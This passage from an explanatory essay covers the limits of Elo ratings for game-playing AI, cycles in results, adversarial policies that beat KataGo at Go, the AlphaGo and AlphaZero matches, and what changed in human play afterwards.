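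The first part is the difference in strength between $i$ and $j$. The second, the cyclic part, is how much better or worse $i$ does against $j$ than that difference implies. For each player, the cyclic part adds up to zero across all opponents. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) credits a split of this kind to David Balduzzi and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018.

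Suppose A scores 70% against B, B scores 70% against C, and C scores 70% against A. A score of 70% corresponds to a gap of 147 points.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +147 | −147 | 0 |
| B | −147 | 0 | +147 | 0 |
| C | +147 | −147 | 0 | 0 |

All three ratings are equal, so the Elo formula predicts a 50% score in every match and is wrong by 20 percentage points each time. Playing more games doesn't reduce this error. Over 1,000 games between A and B, the formula predicts 500 points for A, but A will score about 700.

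The cyclic part can make forecasts wrong even when no cycle appears in the results. If A, B and C have strengths of 200, 100 and 0 and the cyclic part stays the same, A leads B by 247 points, B leads C by 247, and A leads C by only 53. Each player still beats those rated below it more often than not, but A scores 58% against C, whereas the ratings predict 76%. If the gaps between A and B and between B and C were only 50 points, C would usually beat A and the cycle would reappear.

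### Adding a player can reverse the order

Bertrand and colleagues show that Elo ratings can also rank players wrongly when the results contain no cycle. In an example of the type they describe, player 1 scores 55% against each of the others, and player 2 scores 95% against player 3. Player 1 is the best because it beats both opponents. But when each pair plays equally often, fitted Elo ratings rank players by total score. Over 100 games per pair, player 1 scores 110 points and player 2 scores 140. The fitted ratings therefore place player 2 about 77 points above player 1 and predict that player 1 will score 39% against player 2, when it actually scores 55%.

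Without player 3, player 1 would be rated 35 points above player 2. Adding player 3, a weak opponent that only player 2 can crush, reverses their order even though neither of them has changed.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player a second number, its consistency $v$, alongside its strength $s$. When the results are free of cycles, the logarithm of the odds that $i$ beats $j$ becomes

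$$v_i v_j (s_i - s_j)$$

A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. In the example, player 1 is strong but inconsistent, and the method ranks it correctly. More generally, the researchers prove that any table of results is a sum of simple components, each described by two numbers per player, and that at most one of them is free of cycles.

The researchers tested the method by hiding a fifth of the results in tables from many games and predicting them from the rest. On average, their predictions were better than Elo's, and the improvement was largest in games known for cycles. In Connect Four, adding more components didn't improve the predictions, and they could not explain why.

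### The spinning top

How much the cyclic part matters may depend on how good the players are. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy have a common shape, with strength as height and the amount of cycling as width. At middling strength, many styles beat one another in cycles. There are few such cycles near the top, because the better player tends to win whatever the style, and few at the very bottom, among players who lose to everybody. The shape is therefore wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, like a spinning top.

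The proof that enormous cycles exist uses strategies that no sensible player would choose. Each player uses its early moves to signal an identity number. Both then look up the two numbers in a shared table, and the player it names as the loser loses on purpose. The table can produce any pattern of results, including a cycle through all the strategies. On a full-size Go board, players can signal about 1,000 bits before the outcome is settled, so there is a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof doesn't show that cycles matter among players who are trying to win.

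The researchers sampled about 1,000 agents per game. Most were search programs that looked between zero and nine moves ahead or ran 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations, with 50 random seeds for each setting. Some tried to lose, so that the sample would include the weakest play. To measure width, the researchers found the mixture of agents that no single agent could beat on average, set aside every agent in that mixture as the first cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. Rock, paper and scissors form one cluster of three, while players who all differ in strength and whose results follow the Elo formula exactly form clusters of one.

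In all nine real games they tested, which did not include chess or full-size Go, the clusters were largest at intermediate strength. Eight were small board games: Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, Connect Four, noughts and crosses, and a version of noughts and crosses in which completing a line loses. The ninth was the video game StarCraft II, for which they used 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program.

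The StarCraft result is weaker evidence than the others. The AlphaStar agents had trained to beat their predecessors, which never trained against them. As Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge, the earliest agents therefore look as if they were designed to lose, and the sample reflects AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft.

The exceptions were mostly games that theorists study rather than games people play for fun. In Blotto, each player secretly divides units among several fields and tries to outnumber the opponent on as many fields as possible. Any fixed division loses to some other division, so the best players have to mix many of them, and the clusters keep growing as playing strength increases. A three-card form of poker showed a similar pattern.

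In *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) found that versions of AlphaGo fell into a nearly strict order of strength, while agents trained to play simulated football had more complicated relations with others of similar strength.

If the hypothesis is right, ratings should predict match results better as programs improve, because fewer opponents have a style that counters theirs. The best programs could still differ in style. Two programs might score the same against every opponent even if one always answers the Ruy Lopez with a knight and the other with a pawn, and a table of results wouldn't show the difference. Even on the 3×3 Go board, the strongest cluster contained more than one agent, which the researchers attributed to the board's symmetries.

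### Cycles among human players

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in more than a billion records of games between people on two chess sites. They grouped players by rating, built a table of average results between the groups, and counted the cycles of three. Both the cycles and the clusters peaked at ratings between 1,300 and 1,700. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck at this level because they meet many styles that counter their own. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape for online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

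This is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems. Each rating group contains players with different openings and plans, so averaging their results hides most of the differences in style that might cause cycles. When two groups had no recorded games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues used the Elo formula's prediction instead, and a table made entirely of such predictions contains no cycles. These gaps are probably most common at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players. The method alone could therefore produce a bulge in the middle, and the observed bulge is at the ratings where most people play.

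Bertrand and colleagues instead treated each person as a separate player. They used 4.7 million games from strong players on Lichess. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main component of the results had no cycles. Results from StarCraft tournaments looked less orderly, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result fits the hypothesis that cycles are rare among strong players, but it leaves out middling players, among whom the hypothesis predicts that cycles are common.

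### Training an opponent to beat one program

None of these tables included an opponent built to beat one particular top program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, but by playing a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. When its tree search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's own network to predict the reply. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

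The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after using 0.13% as much training compute as KataGo. KataGo passed because it rated its position as won, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the rules for computer Go, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained a few hopeless enemy stones. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

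The researchers then trained a second adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. The researchers call this the cyclic attack, after the shape of the stones. The table shows how the second adversary did against KataGo without the correction.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
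|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. It still lost most of the games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. For most of a typical lost game, its estimated chance of winning was above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

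Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to most amateurs. The results form a cycle with very large gaps. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every human who plays normally. With a win rate of 97.3%, the adversary would be 623 points above KataGo in a pool of only those two, but it would be near the bottom of a pool of amateurs.

Wang and colleagues point out that if the spinning-top hypothesis is right, results among highly capable programs should be mostly free of cycles. The hypothesis might still be right, because KataGo could be far from perfect play, where the top is supposed to be narrowest. But the result weakens the sampling evidence. Search programs with different depths and seeds aren't designed to exploit any particular opponent, so a tournament among them can easily miss a losing style that someone would find by searching for it.

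The attack also bears on how well a weaker player can predict a stronger one. The argument about Deep Blue doesn't apply to the adversary, which could consult KataGo's network. But Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He could not have predicted most of the much stronger program's moves, but he won because he could predict that it would neglect a ring of stones until it was too late.

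### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it used a slightly different version of the attack to win 47% of its games against the improved KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

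Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from how convolutional networks process the board. They then trained new attackers against each program.

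| Program attacked | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring of stones | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
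| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. But it had used less than 5% of the compute that went into the program it attacked, and the attack that got KataGo to give away stones had used 6%.

In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the attacker it had just trained on in more than 95% of games when it could search 256 positions per move. A rating based on those games would have made the problem look nearly solved, but the next attacker usually won again, at least when KataGo searched little.

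After the first attack, a forecast that the next one would also use a ring would usually have been right. Most of the reliable attacks were rings, even when the attacker started from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned them, and even against the transformer. The size of the ring and the stones inside it were harder to predict. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, but what KataGo learned from one didn't carry over reliably to the next. A forecaster who expected only rings would also have missed the new attack in which KataGo gives away two stones.

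Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that meets only opponents that reason the same way may never have to learn how rings work. They thought training against a much larger collection of attacks or a varied population of opponents might still produce a full defence.

### Varied teams and handicap games

A varied population can also be stronger than its members' ratings suggest. Suppose two programs both score 50% against a certain opponent. One scores 60% from open positions and 40% from closed ones, and the other does the reverse. A team that picks the right program for each starting position scores 60%, which is worth about 70 rating points more than either program alone. *Diversifying AI* trained AlphaZero policies to play differently from one another and examined such "diversity bonuses" in puzzles and chess matches. A forecast of each member's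 rating wouldn't reveal the bonus, which depends on how the members' weaknesses overlap.

Handicap games show that the order of two programs can depend on the opponent. Stockfish reliably does better than Leela Chess Zero in ordinary chess. But LeelaQueenOdds, a version of Leela that starts without its queen, wins most of its games against people, including strong players who easily beat Stockfish when it also starts without its queen. This comparison rests on players' experience rather than a controlled match, and these games differ from ordinary games between the two programs in the starting position as well as the opponent.

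One likely reason for the reversal is that a program built to play against perfect replies has little basis for choosing a move when it is a queen down, since every move loses. To win, it has to steer towards positions where a person is likely to make a mistake. This ability helps little against Stockfish, which rarely makes such mistakes. If so, a forecaster who knew only the two programs' ratings in ordinary chess would pick the wrong one to give a grandmaster queen odds.

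### Which forecasts depend on the pool

The scaling laws for Hex, Connect Four and Pentago predict how agents will score against others trained in much the same way. In Hex, the slope of the scaling law changed when Jones rated the agents against a single opponent. Neumann and Gros's law still held against a perfect solver weakened by random errors, but such a solver doesn't target an agent's weaknesses.

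In a game that each side starts equally often, a perfect player can't average less than 50% against any opponent, but an almost perfect player has no such guarantee. Suppose an agent has a blind spot that comes up in 1% of its ordinary games and turns an even game into a certain loss. The blind spot lowers its average score by 0.005, or about 3.5 rating points, and experimenters would need tens of thousands of games to notice. But an otherwise equal opponent that could reach the same position in 90% of games would score 95%, which corresponds to a rating advantage of more than 500 points.

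A rating curve can therefore rise smoothly while such a weakness remains, as it evidently did in KataGo. To forecast the worst result rather than the average one, researchers would have to train attackers against programs of several sizes and measure how much compute it takes to beat each. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring scaling laws for adversarial training. The attacks on KataGo don't yet establish such a law, because they differ in the amount of search, the defence and the win rate at which training stopped.

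## Public matches: what experts expected and what the programs played

Researchers found the attacks on KataGo by training opponents to look for a weakness, but most people know game-playing programs from a handful of public matches. A match can show that something happens but not how often. It is useful for judging forecasts only if someone recorded what people expected before play began, and such records are rare.

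### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the professional Go player Fan Hui five games to nil. Fan recalls on Google Arts & Culture that he had found it unthinkable that a program could come close to beating a professional. Five months later, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Lee expected to win in a landslide. The article also records forecasts from two other experts, one of whom backed Lee while the other gave both sides an even chance. AlphaGo won four of the five games, "to everyone's surprise, including ours", as Google put it.

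So experts misjudged the program's strength as well as its moves. Unlike the researchers who fitted scaling laws, outsiders in 2016 had only five games against a weaker human to go on, and AlphaGo had five months to improve after those games. The match against Lee was also a poor measure of its strength, because a score of four out of five is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 28% to 99.5%. AlphaGo could have been 160 Elo points weaker than Lee or 900 points stronger.

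In the second game, AlphaGo made several moves that surprised the expert commentators, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). In the most famous, move 37, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's, at a stage when players usually prefer the third or fourth line. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move convinced him it was creative.

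Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, note that AlphaGo itself estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. A forecaster who expected AlphaGo to play like a person would therefore have had a log loss of 13.3 bits on the move. Giving that forecast 90% weight and spreading the other 10% evenly over the 325 or so empty points, to allow for unusual play, would only have reduced the loss to 11.3 bits.

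The 1-in-10,000 figure is also less extraordinary than it sounds. If 300 of the empty points each had that probability, a person would play on one of them 3% of the time, or about once every 33 moves. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win, had the same estimated probability, so a person can find a move this unlikely too.

In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey asks whether the same trained program would have played the move again. The move must have scored very highly in the search to overcome its low initial probability, but the search also involved random sampling. Running the search many times from the same position would answer the question. Even if the same program would reliably play the move, a program from a second training run might not favor it, as the split over the Ruy Lopez in chess suggests.

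Move 37 is famous partly because AlphaGo won the game. If it had lost, commentators might have remembered the move as a mistake or forgotten it. AlphaGo made several hundred moves in the match, and nobody published a forecast for each one, so the few that people remember can't show how often a good player would have predicted its moves.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

DeepMind announced AlphaZero's 2017 match against Stockfish only after it was over, so there were no public forecasts to test. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64%. Kenneth Regan, whose model of human moves appeared earlier, points out in *Truth From Zero?* (2017) that this score amounts to a lead of only about 100 rating points, though it looks crushing.

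Many chess programmers and players criticised the conditions. Stockfish had one minute for every move, whether it faced an obvious recapture or a critical decision. It played without its usual book of openings and tables of perfect endgame play. Its 64 processor threads shared only one gigabyte of memory for storing evaluations, which critics said made deep searches less accurate. Some readers of Regan's post questioned whether the paper supported all of these claims, but nobody disputed that the memory was small.

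Silver and colleagues' 2018 article reported a longer match under better conditions, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, for a score of 57%, or a lead of about 50 Elo points. AlphaZero was stronger in both matches, but the size of its lead depended on how its opponent was set up.

Grandmasters were more interested in AlphaZero's style. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied its games and found, among other patterns, that it tended to advance the pawns at the edges of the board (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*). After the 2017 match, Kenneth Regan called two bishop moves "ethereal". But DeepMind had released only ten of the 100 games by then, all of them wins, so the first impressions of AlphaZero's style came from games chosen to show it at its best.

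Regan analysed these ten games with other engines and gave the results in reply to readers' questions. He reported each engine's match rate and the average value lost per move.

| Engine used as judge | Matched AlphaZero's move | Matched Stockfish's move | AlphaZero's average error | Stockfish's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo 11.2 | 59.5% | 68.5% | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| Stockfish 8, on one processor core | 57.2% | 72.1% | 0.023 | 0.024 |

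A conventional engine would therefore have predicted well over half of AlphaZero's moves, even in its showpiece wins. The test covered nearly 500 moves, and Regan had called only two of them ethereal. For many of the other moves the engine missed, its choice and AlphaZero's were probably of similar value.

AlphaZero was still harder to predict than Stockfish. Komodo's choices matched Stockfish's moves more often than AlphaZero's, by nine percentage points, which is about three times the standard error of the gap. Another version of Stockfish also matched Stockfish more often, as expected. AlphaZero's lower match rate doesn't seem to come from bad moves, since both engines gave it the smaller average error, though that is expected of a program that wins every game. Regan considered ten games too few for firm conclusions.

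### Championships that prescribe the openings

In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running online competition, the organisers choose the opening moves, mainly because engines that choose for themselves tend to repeat the same few openings and because most games at this level end in a draw when they start from balanced positions. Each pair of engines plays every chosen opening twice, once from each side.

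Draws were common in the 2017 match even though the opponents were unequal. AlphaZero won 25 of its 50 games with White but only three of its 50 with Black, and drew the other 72. The leading engines in TCEC were much closer in strength. According to Regan, TCEC rated Stockfish at 3,226 and Komodo at 3,224 in December 2017. If four games in five were drawn, a 100-game match between them would leave an uncertainty of about 30 points either way, far too much to show which was stronger.

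Slightly unfair openings can help separate two strong engines. From a balanced position, they will probably draw both games. If White starts with an advantage that is almost enough to win, the stronger engine may win with White and draw with Black, for a score of 1½–½. But if the advantage is too large, White wins both games and the engines tie 1–1. The organisers therefore have to predict roughly how a position will turn out between engines far stronger than they are, though they don't have to predict the moves.

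Judging by the draws, the best programs probably have many openings that keep the game even. A program repeats one of them because its settings allow little randomness in its choice of moves.

The rule also limits what TCEC games can show about strategy. When an engine plays a sharp gambit there, the organisers may have chosen it. The engine chooses only the moves after the prescribed opening, from a position it might never have entered by choice. Silver and colleagues also started some of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish from TCEC openings. AlphaZero won that match too, so its lead didn't depend on choosing its own openings.

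### What changed in human Go

In 2017 a later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, three games to nil. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, quote his reaction that not a single human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". If he was right, professional play should have changed a great deal once players could study with such programs. Researchers can check whether it did, because Go historians have collected game records going back centuries.

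Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move it rated best. A smaller difference between the two meant a higher-quality move. To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that made the sequence different from every earlier game in the database.

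The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. The table shows average move quality before and after superhuman programs arrived, adjusted for player and move number. Figures are in percentage points of winning chances, with ordinary moves in the earlier period set to zero.

| | Before | After |
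|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves improved almost twice as much as other moves, by 1.11 points compared with 0.60, but remained slightly worse, by about 0.1 points. The programs appear to have greatly reduced the disadvantage of experimenting.

Shin and colleagues also tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. When the researchers removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the quality of the rest still rose. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point 99% of games have left known sequences. When they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, as if players had already seen them in 2016, the increase in novelty hardly changed.

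These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. Using KataGo to judge moves could also overstate the improvement, because players who study with similar programs may learn to favour the same moves, including mistaken ones.

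Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a much smaller effect on openings. He studied 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. The distribution of these moves changed sharply in 2018, but within a few years it was changing at the same rate as before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared, and the change was much smaller than in the early 1930s, when young Japanese professionals experimented with radically new openings.

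The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. A player can begin with a standard pair of moves and still leave all known sequences by move 10. After stronger programs arrived, players kept the same broad openings but changed the details considerably. Beheim also notes that programs trained without human games came to favour openings that people already played, which is hard to reconcile with Ke Jie's verdict.

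Human players have also become better at predicting such programs' moves. Brinkmann and colleagues describe research in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed 300 years of human games. The players' moves matched the program's more and more often over time, and much more often after 2017. A move that surprised every commentator in 2016 might therefore seem ordinary to a professional who learned the game later.

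### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of their earlier paper, describes a direct test of whether top chess players can learn to anticipate a program's moves. The researchers extracted ideas from AlphaZero's network and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

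They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines from the same search. They then looked for a list of weights $v$ that separated the two:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

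Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activity of one layer of the network at step $t$ of the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity in a worse line. Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values pushes most of them to zero. Each resulting $v$ is a candidate for a concept that is more present in AlphaZero's chosen line than in the worse lines.

To filter the candidate concepts, the researchers took an early checkpoint of the network that rarely chose the finished network's move in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because these concepts fit the network's activity in AlphaZero's games no better than its activity in human games.

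The grandmasters first tried to find the best move in four positions for each concept. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those positions and tried four new positions. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
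| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The first column is a rare measurement of how well the world's best players can predict a stronger program's moves. The 25% applies only to unusually difficult positions, where even a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook to continue an attack on the king. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen to the back row and moved its pieces to the other side of the board.

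Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. This error looks too small, since with whole-number puzzle scores and that pattern of gains and losses it should be at least 0.32. The improvement would still be unlikely to come from chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies.

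The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than learning the particular concepts. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions could help distinguish between these explanations.

Counting only the final answer probably understates what the grandmasters could predict. In the last phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. One considered advancing a pawn on the edge of the board but rejected the move because Black could use a rook to keep an extra pawn. AlphaZero advanced the pawn because it rated the rook as badly placed there.
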